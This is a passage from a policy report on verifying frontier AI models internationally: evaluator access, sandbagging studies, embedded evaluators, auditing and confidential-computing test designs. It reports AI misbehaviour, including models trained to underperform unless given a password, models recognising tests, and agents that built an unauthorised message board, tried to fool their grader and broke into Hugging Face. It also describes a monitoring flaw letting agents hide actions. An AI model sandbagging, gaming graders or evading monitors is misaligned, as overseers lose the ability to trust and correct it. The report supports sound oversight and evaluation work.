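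METR considered none of the three figures robust, and the highest was far beyond the range in which it trusts its tasks. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was below OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement, based on other test scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. A regulator could reason the same way, but it would have to rely partly on evidence from the company it was regulating.

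### Why a low score may not clear a model

A model can score below a threshold because it lacks a capability or because the evaluators failed to elicit it, which researchers call under-elicitation. The reading test in San Francisco is a mild example. The British and American scores differed by more than nine points, mainly because the teams instructed the model differently. If the British team had found the model below a threshold, that would have shown only that it scored below the threshold with basic instructions.

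Evaluators can make such a finding more convincing by showing that extra effort doesn't help. In the Vancouver hacking tests, doubling an agent's processing budget from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens (short pieces of text) produced almost no additional successes, so the budget probably wasn't limiting the models. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* cautions that more capable models might make better use of a larger budget.

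Deliberate underperformance, or "sandbagging", is harder to rule out. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) gave investigators five models. Two had been trained to do badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password, and three were honest but had distracting habits, such as using double negatives. After 160 person-hours of studying the models' answers and internal activity, the investigators classified only one of the five correctly. After another 80 person-hours, in which they could also train the models, they got two right.

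Training the sandbagging models on a single correct answer restored their full performance. It sometimes improved the honest models too, so a higher score after training didn't prove that anyone had cheated. That uncertainty may not matter much for a capability rule, because the regulator needs to know what the model can do more than why it scored badly at first. A finding of "below the threshold" would therefore be more credible if the evaluators could retrain the model. With only black-box access, they would have to rely on better instructions, which didn't reliably expose the sandbagging.

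The experiment used versions of one open model trained to underperform, so it can't show how often frontier models sandbag. Taylor and colleagues also warn that real sandbagging might be harder to undo with training. But the setup resembles a serious enforcement problem, in which a developer trains a model to fool foreign inspectors.

A model may also recognise that it is being tested. In the Vancouver exercise, reviewers noticed at least two cases in one model and five in the other across the 156 English tasks on fraud and data leaks. METR saw "substantial situational awareness" in GPT-5.6 Sol but didn't give a rate. These observations probably understate the problem, since a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. NAAIMES describes how to measure this as an open research question.

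Rules about behaviour are especially hard to test if a model can recognise tests, because it could behave well only when it thinks someone is checking. A model can also behave worse in a test than it would in real use. One agent in the Vancouver exercise created a fake identity for a social security application while calling the request an exercise about a fictional character. It might have refused if it had believed the request was real. For rules about capability, recognising a test matters mainly if the model responds by performing below its ability.

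METR found GPT-5.6 Sol's obvious misconduct somewhat reassuring, because OpenAI had detected and reported instances of it. METR would worry more if future models showed much less misconduct, since they might have learned to hide it. A clean result on a behaviour test could therefore mean a model was safer or better at avoiding detection. METR thinks telling these apart would require deep access to a company's internal systems.

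### Would a common danger threshold help?

Evaluators who agreed on a model's abilities could still reach different verdicts if they used different thresholds. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 defines "Critical" self-improvement as fully automated AI research. A sign of this would be either an agent better than human research scientists or a new generation of models developed in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, with that pace lasting several months. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of May 2025 set a threshold at fully automating the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic. Google DeepMind's framework from the same year included a threshold for automating the work of any team of AI researchers at Google, at a similar cost.

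A model that could replace a junior researcher but not outperform the best scientists would cross Anthropic's threshold but remain below OpenAI's "Critical" level. OpenAI defines its lower "High" level by comparing a model's benefit to that of giving every OpenAI researcher a skilled mid-career engineer as an assistant. Foreign evaluators would struggle to apply thresholds based on a company's own staff, because they would need to know what those staff do.

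A common threshold would have to specify the tasks, the model version and the state of its safeguards. It would also have to specify which tools evaluators can use, how much computing power and preparation time they get, and whether they may retrain the model. Governments would need to agree in advance how to score cheating, broken tasks and occasional successes. They would also need to decide how much certainty a verdict requires and whether unclear evidence counts against the developer or the regulator.

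Even a detailed threshold would need regular revision, since models can outgrow the tasks, as GPT-5.6 Sol may have done. Publishing the tasks would make a verdict easier to repeat but easier to game. Keeping some tasks secret and replacing them often would reduce this risk, but evaluators would have to show that the new tasks were equally difficult.

### Enforcing process rules first

Governments could enforce process rules before they agree on how to measure danger. They could require an outside evaluation before release, with a test plan written before testing begins and complete logs afterwards. Evaluators in two countries would rarely disagree about whether a report exists or was dated before the release. Much of the network's advice on record-keeping could become binding with few changes.

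Under this approach, however, a developer can comply without anyone learning whether the model is dangerous. METR's work on GPT-5.6 Sol might satisfy a rule that required only an independent evaluation, even though METR couldn't reliably estimate the model's time horizon. METR warned against treating the evaluation as formal oversight. It had signed a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on confidential information. METR reported that OpenAI's review did not change its conclusions.

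A stronger process rule could forbid such vetoes and set a minimum standard for the evaluation, including access to a version of the model without safeguards. It could also specify what happens when the result is inconclusive, such as further tests or a limited release. Under such a rule, a regulator could have acted on METR's evaluation without choosing among the three figures. Developers would reasonably object to having a release held back because the tests are weak, so the rule would also need to limit how long an inconclusive result could delay it.

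## Who could carry out the evaluations?

Five kinds of organisation could evaluate frontier models under an international agreement: the developers themselves, private auditors and non-profits, national AI institutes, a network of institutes that accept each other's results, and a new international agency. An evaluator needs the expertise to find what a developer missed and enough independence to report it. It also needs a legal mandate to obtain the model, and money and computing power to test it. If the agreement includes rival states, each state must also trust the evaluator's results. As of December 2026, no candidate meets all these conditions.

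| Evaluator | Expertise | Independence | Legal mandate | Money and computing power | Acceptable to a rival state? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | Highest | None | Not needed, since they hold the models | Ample | No |
| Private auditors and non-profits | High, but few people | Mixed: developers control access and sometimes pay | Usually none; access by contract | Small; some use developers' computing power | Unlikely |
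| National AI institutes | High in the UK and US | Independent of developers but not of governments | Strong in the EU; voluntary access in the UK and US | About $80–90 million a year in the UK, $10–15 million in the US | Unlikely |
| Network of institutes | Members' combined expertise | Members can check each other | None of its own | Depends on members | Not to China, which is outside it |
| International agency | Would have to recruit | Depends on who funds and appoints it | Would need a treaty | Would need contributions from states | Best prospect |

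Developers will do much of the testing, because they have the chips, the training records and the staff who built the model. They can also test a model during training, long before outsiders see it. But a company that would lose money from a bad result can't be the only judge of its own compliance. Its results are more useful as a declaration that another evaluator can check, and that the company may have to explain if it proves false.

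### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed in a September 2026 essay that AI companies bring outside evaluators into their offices. These "embedded evaluators" would work alongside staff and study models during development, whereas most earlier evaluators received a nearly finished model. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised that evaluators at his company would also have "employee-like access". According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*, Anthropic compares its arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators station inspectors permanently in the largest banks. Embedded evaluators are there by invitation, without the legal powers that bank inspectors have.

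The first evaluator Anthropic named was Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Anthropic pays for the work and that the two companies already had a joint business group. A group of evaluators published an open letter arguing against such ties.

METR's arrangement with Anthropic is closer to what Amodei proposed. In October, six METR employees received company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Anthropic can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may publicly challenge, but it can't veto METR's findings. Anthropic gives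 other evaluators less freedom. SecureBio, a non-profit reviewing chemical and biological risks, does narrow reviews and needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with the evaluators METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. It said the agreements supported its commitments under the White House Accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall well short of Altman's promise.

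In the longest engagement with a published length, six people from Apollo will spend four months assessing whether models could covertly work against OpenAI and whether the company would notice. METR will look for unintended behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for successful attempts. Transluce has six weeks to examine OpenAI's own tests and can't publish results about models used only inside the company. Goodfire, which analyses models' internal workings, will mainly advise OpenAI's researchers. None of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, which a regulator enforcing a process rule would most need to know.

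OpenAI also has considerable control over the evidence. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that in many cases the company approves each member of an assessor's team and can choose which staff they talk to. Apollo can publish what it learns from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can disclose the refusal. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objected that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages.

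OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). It also said that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. The reply is a reasonable defence of a pilot programme, but OpenAI would still decide whether to grant such requests.

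Evaluators with even restricted access can find problems that an outside test would miss. METR and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, each sent one researcher to OpenAI between 21 July and 11 August to examine how the company monitors its agents. They found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitoring system, according to Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public received a broad summary. OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws affecting its working safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this.

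### METR's investigation of the Hugging Face breach

Evaluators may also need access after something has gone wrong. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI let two METR employees and a Redwood researcher investigate on its premises. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that OpenAI initially gave the investigators two days, then invited them back twice in August, for a total of six days.

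The investigators reviewed about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files from a message board the agents had set up without permission. They also interviewed nine OpenAI researchers in depth. About 1,200 agents had used the board, and about 700 joined the attack. The agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the program scoring their test worked so that they could fool it.

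The return visits gave the investigators much better evidence. They started with about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the third visit, OpenAI provided 1,196 transcripts, which it found with a simpler search for agents that had used the board. To check whether these were complete, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agents that wrote them. They concluded that the agents in their files accounted for well over 95% of the board's relevant activity. An inspector could use the same method on a less cooperative company. But OpenAI supplied both the messages and the transcripts, and a company that supplies both could hide agents by removing them from both.

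The investigators couldn't answer several important questions. They couldn't query the main model involved, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it, and they had no direct access to data in the company's infrastructure. The agreed scope excluded earlier incidents during training, the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems, the company's safeguards and its planned fixes. The Decoder reported that, according to METR, a thorough investigation would let outsiders run every model involved and search the training data for similar behaviour.

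The records were not fully reliable. OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator permissions on a system that hosted it. Wijk and colleagues thought it unlikely that agents had altered the board significantly, but couldn't rule it out. An international agreement could require developers to preserve such records as soon as they discover an incident.

Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators delegated much of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the incident. These agents made mistakes that the investigators didn't notice for some time. The investigators estimated that the analysis used about $400,000 worth of computing, which OpenAI provided free. An evaluator without the developer's help would have had to pay for this or analyze much less of the material.

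### Auditors who depend on their clients

The main objection to private auditors is that they rely on business from the companies they judge. A developer may not rehire an auditor that criticises it, and can look for a more lenient one.

METR's experience suggests that refusing payment doesn't fully solve this. It took no money from OpenAI for the Hugging Face investigation, but its staff acknowledged that it relies on good relationships with companies. They were also aware that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in, and said this affected some drafting and redaction decisions, though they stood by their conclusions. A less scrupulous auditor might make larger concessions without disclosing them.

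Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, reply that many industries already rely on private auditors who see confidential information and publish conclusions that outsiders can use. Without them, the public would have to trust either the developers or governments that may lack the necessary expertise. They propose to make auditors more independent in several ways:

- Auditors would disclose their financial relationships with developers.
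- Standard contract terms would make it harder for a developer to shop for a favourable auditor.
- People moving between developers and auditors, in either direction, would have to wait before taking up the new job.
- An accreditation programme would certify auditors at different levels and for different specialities.
- A non-profit "auditor of auditors" could withdraw accreditation from those that did poor work.

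The last proposal is modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the US Congress created in 2002, after the Enron scandal, to supervise the firms that audit listed companies. The AI version would write its own standards, subject to final government approval. Brundage and colleagues also want urgent work on ways of paying auditors that would make them less dependent on the companies they audit. Several of the paper's contributors work for METR, Apollo or Transluce, which might seek accreditation under such a scheme, though the proposals would also restrict how those organisations operate.

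Some evidence from outside AI suggests that changing who pays auditors can help. In the Indian state of Gujarat, Esther Duflo and other economists tested a system in which pollution auditors were randomly assigned to factories, paid from a common fund and had some of their measurements rechecked. The auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories cut their pollution. A fund for AI audits could work similarly, with developers paying a levy and a public body choosing the auditor. But random assignment would be harder because so few organisations can evaluate a frontier model.

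For the same reason, strict rules on waiting periods could exclude many of the people who understand frontier models best. In April 2026, the White House removed Collin Burns as head of the American government's testing centre four days after he started. Officials were concerned about his ties to Anthropic, his former employer, although he had given up his shares in the company to take the job, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*.

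Even with payment and hiring rules, auditors would still depend on developers for access, so a legal right to enter and inspect is probably more important. American legislators have drafted bills that would partly address this. The Frontier Act would require annual compliance audits of larger developers, according to Transformer's *DeepSeek's boss made the case for export controls*. Another draft would have the government license auditors but wouldn't require developers to follow the auditors' recommendations.

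None of this would make an American auditor acceptable to China. If the American government approved the accreditation standards, China could reasonably see the auditors as working for a rival state. Private auditors are more likely to be useful between allies, or as contractors to a body that both sides accept.

### National AI institutes

The American centre began as the AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It is still part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, in the Commerce Department, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026).

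CAISSI receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the budget of the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), according to Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House*. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts CAISSI's funding at about $15 million this year because it includes half of a $10 million loan spread over two years. It estimates that UK AISI has almost six times CAISSI's funding and more than three times its staff. Both comparisons imply a UK AISI budget of roughly $80–90 million. If CAISSI had to pay for its computing, 25 investigations on the computing scale of METR's Hugging Face investigation would use up its $10 million appropriation.

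Both institutes have expert staff. In 2025, the American centre found two security flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent and combined them with another technique in an attack that worked about half the time, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (2025). But the documents that OpenAI and Anthropic published with their mid-2026 models listed several flaws found by the British institute and none found by the American one.

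The American centre has good access to models but no legal right to it. By May 2026, Google, Microsoft, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to let it test models before release. The centre, then still called CAISI, said it had completed more than 40 evaluations and that developers often gave it versions with weaker safeguards or none. The British institute has no direct regulatory powers, so it also depends on developers' cooperation.

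Government ownership protects an evaluator from commercial pressure but exposes it to political pressure. In June 2026, the Trump administration stopped the American centre from publishing its assessments. In November, the Associated Press reported that the centre had no permanent leader and that officials had asked its staff to report informally to a White House office. Some observers thought closer ties to the president might bring the centre more money and influence. Such ties would also give a foreign government more reason to doubt the centre's findings about American models.

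Congress could make the centre more stable. The House science committee advanced a bill in June to establish it in law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill would raise the centre's funding to $20 million, but that would still be about a quarter of the British budget.

The EU's AI Office has legal powers that the other two lack, but it has only about 125 people. Any outside experts it hires may come from the same small group of organisations that developers already invite in.

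China divides the work among several bodies. The Cyberspace Administration can inspect public AI services, while state-backed organisations such as the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology do technical testing. In February 2025, Chinese institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association as a counterpart to AI safety institutes abroad. It is a coalition of existing organisations with no regulatory powers. Comparable figures for its budget and staff don't appear to be public.

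Rival governments would have trouble trusting any of these institutes. The American centre's agreements are meant partly to inform the US government about international AI competition, and they allow testing in classified settings. A Chinese developer that gave the centre a model would have to assume that American intelligence agencies might learn from it. An American developer would have the same worry about Chinese state testers.

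### A network without China

The international network of institutes could reduce duplicate testing among allies. If its ten members recognised each other's results, a smaller member such as Kenya could rely on a British test of an American model without building an expensive laboratory. The members could also review each other's work, which would make it harder for one government to protect its own companies.

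The network's members have compared methods and published voluntary guidance, but they have not yet agreed to treat each other's results as proof of compliance. The network also has no power to obtain a model from a developer.

The network removed "safety" from its name in 2025, which suggests that its members want to keep the work technical. The American and British institutes had made the same change earlier that year. Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, presented the American change as a move away from regulation, although FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* found that the institute's main role would stay about the same. The network's change probably made it easier for the United States to remain a member. It also makes the network a less obvious place to decide whether a company has broken a safety rule.

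China's absence limits the network most. Members could still test Chinese models sold or openly published in their countries. But they couldn't examine a model that a Chinese company used only internally, and China would have no reason to accept their findings on American models. The members could invite China to joint exercises without recognising China's results, which would at least give the two sides some experience comparing methods.

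### Would a new international agency do better?

An international agency could test American and Chinese models with the same methods and report to both governments. Its staff could come from many countries, so neither government would have to accept the other's institute as the judge of its models. Countries with few AI experts would also help decide which risks the agency examined.

Building an international agency would be slow. Governments would have to negotiate a treaty, agree on a budget and give the agency a legal right to examine models. It would compete for staff with developers that can pay far more. It would hold secrets from every major developer, making it an attractive target for spies. A powerful state could weaken it by withholding money or blocking appointments, much as the White House has been able to sideline CAISI.

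The agency could inspect models itself or supervise national inspectors. If it inspected them itself, its staff would visit the developer, confirm which model they had been given and run the tests. They would not have to trust the developer's government. But the developer would have to admit foreign inspectors, and the agency would need enough people and computing power to cover every frontier model.

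A supervisory agency would leave the tests to national institutes and check whether they were doing their job. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN body, works this way. It audits how well states oversee aviation safety, while national authorities inspect the airlines. An AI agency could review an institute's methods and records, watch some of its tests and repeat a few. This would be cheaper, and fewer foreigners would see the developer's secrets.

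Supervision works well when a company might deceive its own government. It is much weaker when the government helps the company cheat, which is what rivals fear most. It would help if the agency repeated some tests at random. If it repeated one test in ten and always recognised a false result, a government that falsified one test would have a 10% chance of being caught, and one that falsified ten would have about a 65% chance. That might deter routine cheating, but a state could still take the risk for a single model that gave it a military advantage. For models above an agreed danger level, the agency would therefore need to run the tests itself, or at least have its own staff present. The record of international nuclear inspectors, discussed later, gives some idea of how much access states will allow.

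Allies could start with supervision, since they have institutes and less reason to suspect each other. The United States and China would probably need direct inspection of their most capable models from the beginning. They would also have to agree on the inspectors. Each government would want to reject suspected spies, but an unlimited right to reject inspectors would give it the same control over them that critics object to at OpenAI. A treaty could let each state reject a fixed number of inspectors and treat further refusals as a possible violation.

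## How could evaluators examine a model without exposing its secrets?

Even inspectors whom both governments accepted would have to examine things a developer wants to keep secret. These include the model's weights, as well as training data and code that contain methods competitors could use. If a government has adapted a model for military work, the model's answers might reveal state secrets. Brundage and colleagues call this problem the transparency-security trade-off, a term from arms control. The evidence that would show compliance is often secret itself, or hard to separate from other secrets.

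Evaluators also have secrets to protect, because their test questions lose value if a developer trains a model on them. This can happen by accident when questions sent to one model end up in the training data for the next. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of 31 models that found strong evidence of leaked test questions in about half of them. Some questions, such as those about making biological weapons, are dangerous to share at all. If the evaluator works for a rival government, its hacking tests might also reveal which software flaws that government knows about.

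Chemical weapons inspectors deal with a similar conflict through managed access, which a later section covers. For AI, the options range from limiting what evaluators can see to running the test on a machine that neither side can look inside.

### What evaluators learn from each kind of access

Evaluators with black-box access see the model's answers and sometimes its written reasoning. Failing to elicit a dangerous answer proves little, partly because such answers can be rare. If a model gives a dangerous answer once in every 10,000 attempts, evaluators would need about 30,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it even once. They can learn more if the developer turns off the filters around the model and provides a "helpful-only" version that hasn't been trained to refuse harmful requests.

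Grey-box access adds some information about the model's internals, such as the probability it assigns to each possible next token. Evaluators can multiply these probabilities to calculate how likely the model is to give a particular answer without waiting for it to appear, though the result applies only to that exact wording. They may also be able to retrain the model on their own data, which can bring out hidden abilities, as it did in the sandbagging experiment. But evaluators can also use the probabilities to work out the model's size and parts of its design, and if their retraining data leaked, it could help criminals remove a model's safeguards.

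White-box access lets evaluators read and change all of a model's internal activity and retrain the model towards any goal. They can look for internal signs of lying, or alter the activity to see whether hidden abilities emerge. This supports the strongest conclusions, though the investigators in the sandbagging experiment misjudged most of the models even after studying their internal activity. White-box access also makes the weights easier to reconstruct. However, evaluators don't need their own copy, because they can send instructions to a model that stays on the developer's servers.

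*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) defines three access levels by combining these kinds of access with information and time.

| Level | Access to the model | Information and time | When it might be suitable | Use as of January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box, including versions with fewer safeguards | Outline of training data, system prompt, details of safeguards; at least 20 business days | Minor updates and low-risk models | Black-box access common, but often for much less time |
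| AL2 | Grey-box, including retraining and token probabilities | Also the developer's test methods and deployment settings; at least 20 business days | Models with significantly greater abilities | Developers had provided some of the parts |
| AL3 | White-box | Also full internal test reports and a detailed breakdown of training data; more than 20 business days | Major advances, or releases that depend on the test result | Outside evaluators had not tried white-box access on closed models |

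The levels are meant to clarify the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which requires signatories to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access but doesn't define what that means in practice. The Code treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but the outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. Charnock and colleagues think developers could already provide AL2 without serious security risks. METR's later arrangement with Anthropic gives outsiders much more information than was usual in January but excludes the model's architecture, so it is probably not full white-box access.

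An international agreement would need to list the tools evaluators can use, because researchers define "black-box" and "grey-box" access differently. Charnock and colleagues count access to the model's raw scores for each possible next token as grey-box. Brundage and colleagues include it in their most basic kind of audit, which they describe as black-box.

### How much deception could an audit detect?

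Full access to one model doesn't show whether the developer has another. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of whole companies. At the higher levels, auditors rely less on what the company tells them.

| Level | What the auditors do | What they could still miss | Estimated cost | When it might be feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Test one system for weeks or a few months, mostly through black-box access | Any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 | Already done in early pilots |
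| AAL-2, moderate | Spend months with grey-box access, internal documents and staff interviews | Secret training runs and sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Monitor the company for years, with white-box access and authority to examine anything | Tampering with monitoring equipment or chips | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027, with major investment |
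| AAL-4, very high | Use several independent teams, unannounced inspections and hardware checks | Completely new ways of cheating | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027, with major investment |

The costs and dates are rough estimates from January 2026. Audits at the two lower levels can catch carelessness and false claims, but they assume that the company isn't actively deceiving the auditors. Those audits may be enough for a regulator or an ally. Even AAL-3 would not satisfy a government that expected the company to take every opportunity to cheat. Brundage and colleagues think AAL-4, which they call "treaty-grade", may be necessary to verify an agreement between the United States and China.

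Brundage and colleagues describe only AAL-1 as already practised. The embedded evaluations that began in autumn 2026 have some features of AAL-2, such as staff interviews and months of work. But AAL-2 auditors are supposed to examine the company's practices broadly, whereas OpenAI's evaluators each have a narrow assignment and limited control over whom they interview.

Brundage and colleagues give three reasons why the two highest levels aren't feasible yet. Auditors would have to know that nothing important was missing from their evidence, but an employee could carry the weights out of a data centre on a USB stick. They would also need continuous monitoring, since a company can switch off a safeguard moments after an inspection. Finally, more complete evidence would contain more secrets.

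Zero-knowledge proofs, a mathematical method that lets a developer prove a statement about a model without revealing anything else about it, might eventually help with the last problem. Nobody would have to trust an auditor with the weights, but the calculations are still too slow to be practical for frontier models. Companies could start sooner with background checks on auditors, rewards for whistleblowers and rules that let each auditor see only part of the secret material. Those measures would probably reassure rival governments less, because a state can train a spy to pass a background check.

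### A protected test, step by step

Harack and colleagues propose using a neutral data centre and confidential computing to let rival states test a model without showing each other the model or the test. Suppose a developer in one country must have a model tested before release, and an evaluator from a rival country has written the questions. The test could work as follows.

The developer commits to the weights using a hash function, a calculation that turns any file into a short string. Changing a single number in the file would produce a completely different string, and no practical method is known for finding two files with the same one. The developer hashes the weights *w* together with a long random number *r* to get the cryptographic commitment *c* = *H*(*w*, *r*), where *H* is the hash function, then publishes *c* and keeps *w* and *r* secret. The random number stops outsiders from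 using *c* to check guesses about the weights.

The parties need to trust only the hash function, which cryptographers can study openly. But a commitment doesn't show that the developer chose the right model, because a developer could commit to many versions and submit only the safest. Trask and colleagues cite research showing that one company tested 27 private versions of a model on a public leaderboard and published the best result. The agreement could require the developer to say what each committed version is for and let the evaluator choose which ones to test.

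**Both sides inspect the test site.** The site would be a data centre in a country not closely aligned with either side. Both governments would check the building and its equipment, monitor them continuously and approve everything that entered or left. They would have to trust the host country not to seize the site by force. Harack and colleagues suggest that each side might insist on being able to erase all the data without the other's consent.

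They would also have to trust the chips. Inspectors can't examine the whole structure of an advanced chip without destroying it. They could destroy a random sample to look for tampering, but this wouldn't reveal whether someone had stolen the remaining chips' secret keys. Nvidia, Intel and AMD, whose chips offer confidential computing, are American, so China might suspect that the US government had obtained keys or knew of a hidden flaw.

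A determined state might also break in remotely. In 2025, Harack and colleagues wrote that no civilian AI data centre was believed to be secure against a serious attack by a state with strong hacking abilities. They expected that building a secure one would take years of intense work. A site that held the best models of several countries would be an especially attractive target.

Before the developer sends the model's weights or the evaluator sends the test questions, each asks the machine for an attestation, a signed report containing hashes of the software the machine has loaded. The machine signs the report with a secret key built into its chip, and a manufacturer's certificate confirms that the chip is genuine. Each side compares the hashes with those of the software it has approved. Ideally, both can build the software themselves from published code and get identical hashes. If everything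 matches, they send the weights and questions in encrypted form. The machine decrypts them internally and keeps its memory encrypted with a temporary key.

Trask and colleagues explain that this protects both sides unless the chip's manufacturer and the data centre's operator work together to cheat. A skilled enough attacker might not need their help. MIRI warns that current chips are not designed to stop a well-resourced attacker from extracting their secret keys, which could be used to make an ordinary computer look like a protected one. Attackers can also extract data by measuring a chip's power use about 1,000 times a second, even with confidential computing turned on, so the site would have to keep such detailed measurements from both parties.

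**An agreed program runs the test.** The program recalculates *c* to confirm that it has the committed weights, then gives the model the questions and grades its answers. Both sides must approve the program, but each may want to hide some of its own code. Trask and colleagues would let the parties hide code that uses only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out of the machine. A mistake in the list or in an approved function could still leak data.

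The evaluator could also design the test to steal information. It could ask a military model about the operations it was built for, or hide code in the grading program that encodes pieces of the weights in the scores. Harack and colleagues suggest developing "meta-evaluations" to check that a secret test does what its author claims, though they accept that such checks may never be perfect. The developer could cheat too, by writing code that recognises a test question and replaces the model's answer with a safer one. The developer should therefore commit to the code as well as the weights.

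The program releases only the result, because the less information it releases, the less it can leak. A verdict of "pass" or "fail" contains at most one bit. A score from 0 to 100 with one decimal place has 1,001 possible values, so it can carry almost ten bits. A thousand such scores could carry about 10,000 bits, enough for roughly 200 words of text. This is far too little to steal a frontier model, but it could reveal a password or a military secret. Harack and colleagues mention signalling a one-bit result with a flag that observers could see from outside the building.

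But a one-bit result is hard to check for mistakes. In the San Francisco joint exercise, the teams explained Singapore's low mathematics score by comparing code and transcripts, which neither side could do freely when the material is secret. If the parties disputed a result, they could send in human assessors to read the secret material. Harack and colleagues suggest that these assessors might have to agree not to work for any government or major AI company for several years. In an extreme case, they might have to live at an isolated site for years, which the researchers think would be unworkable in most situations.

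**A later check can confirm that the released model is the one that was tested.** Without it, a developer could submit a weak model for testing and sell a stronger one. The machines that serve customers could produce attestations showing that they had loaded weights matching *c*. Commercial services already offer something similar. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes a Microsoft service with a publicly verifiable policy that specifies the approved versions of the model, the software running it, and the system prompt (its standing instructions).

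Exact matching would cause practical problems because any update to the weights changes the hash. Developers often compress models to make them cheaper to run, and each compressed version would need its own commitment and at least a short test. The check would also have to cover system prompts, filters and tools, which can change a model's behavior without changing its weights.

If the developer's machines can't produce attestations, evaluators could compare the public model's answers with statistical patterns recorded during the test. Brundage and colleagues say that researchers don't yet understand this method's limits well. There has been little research on whether it could detect a new filter or system prompt. Neither method would reveal a different model running on machines that the developer left out of the check, which is a problem for monitoring whole data centres.

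### What the pilots have tested

In a small first pilot in 2024, the non-profit OpenMined worked with Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute to test GPT-2, a model from 2019, on five rows of biology data. The pilot showed that the basic method worked, but it didn't protect anything valuable.

In November 2026, Trask and colleagues reported a more realistic pilot with Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a commercial Google model whose weights are secret. AVERI, a non-profit that works on AI auditing, supplied questions from a safety test owned by MLCommons, an industry association. The questions, which no model had ever processed, covered subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. The model ran on a single protected Nvidia chip in Google's cloud. Singapore's institute also tested the model with its own secret questions about harmful content in Singapore.

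The pilot showed that a company and an outside evaluator could both bring real secrets to a test. But the evaluators had to trust Google more than the design intended:

- Google owned the model and operated the cloud, and its services signed and checked the attestation.
- Some of Google's code was proprietary, and the team decided that rewriting it would take too much work. The evaluators therefore couldn't inspect all the code or confirm that it used only approved functions. AVERI was told about this and accepted it.
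- Outsiders couldn't rebuild all the system software and get an identical copy, because the process used private signing keys.

These compromises are reasonable when a company and evaluators cooperate, but a rival government would probably reject them because they require trust in the party being checked. Many of the paper's authors work for Google or OpenMined, which developed the software, so an attempt by independent experts to break the system would be useful evidence.

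The pilot was also less ambitious than the protected test described above. AVERI's staff decrypted and graded the model's answers, which means the answers themselves left the machine, not just a score. This is acceptable for a model the public can already query, but it might not be for a military one. The evaluators had only black-box access, and they didn't retrain the model or study its internal activity.

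Speed is unlikely to be the main obstacle for small models. Trask and colleagues put the extra computing overhead below 5%, citing Nvidia's own figures. Most of the difficulty came from legal agreements and code review. Frontier models are a harder engineering problem because they need many chips, and the connections between those chips must also be protected. The team next aims to run protected tests on clusters of chips.

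*AI Security Priorities* (2026) describes collaborations between Microsoft and OpenAI and between Amazon and Anthropic to bring protected computing to models that serve customers. Developers have still deployed much less equipment for secure testing than existing methods would allow. A regulator could narrow this gap by requiring a protected test for one model a year, which would also give evaluators practice before a treaty depended on the method.

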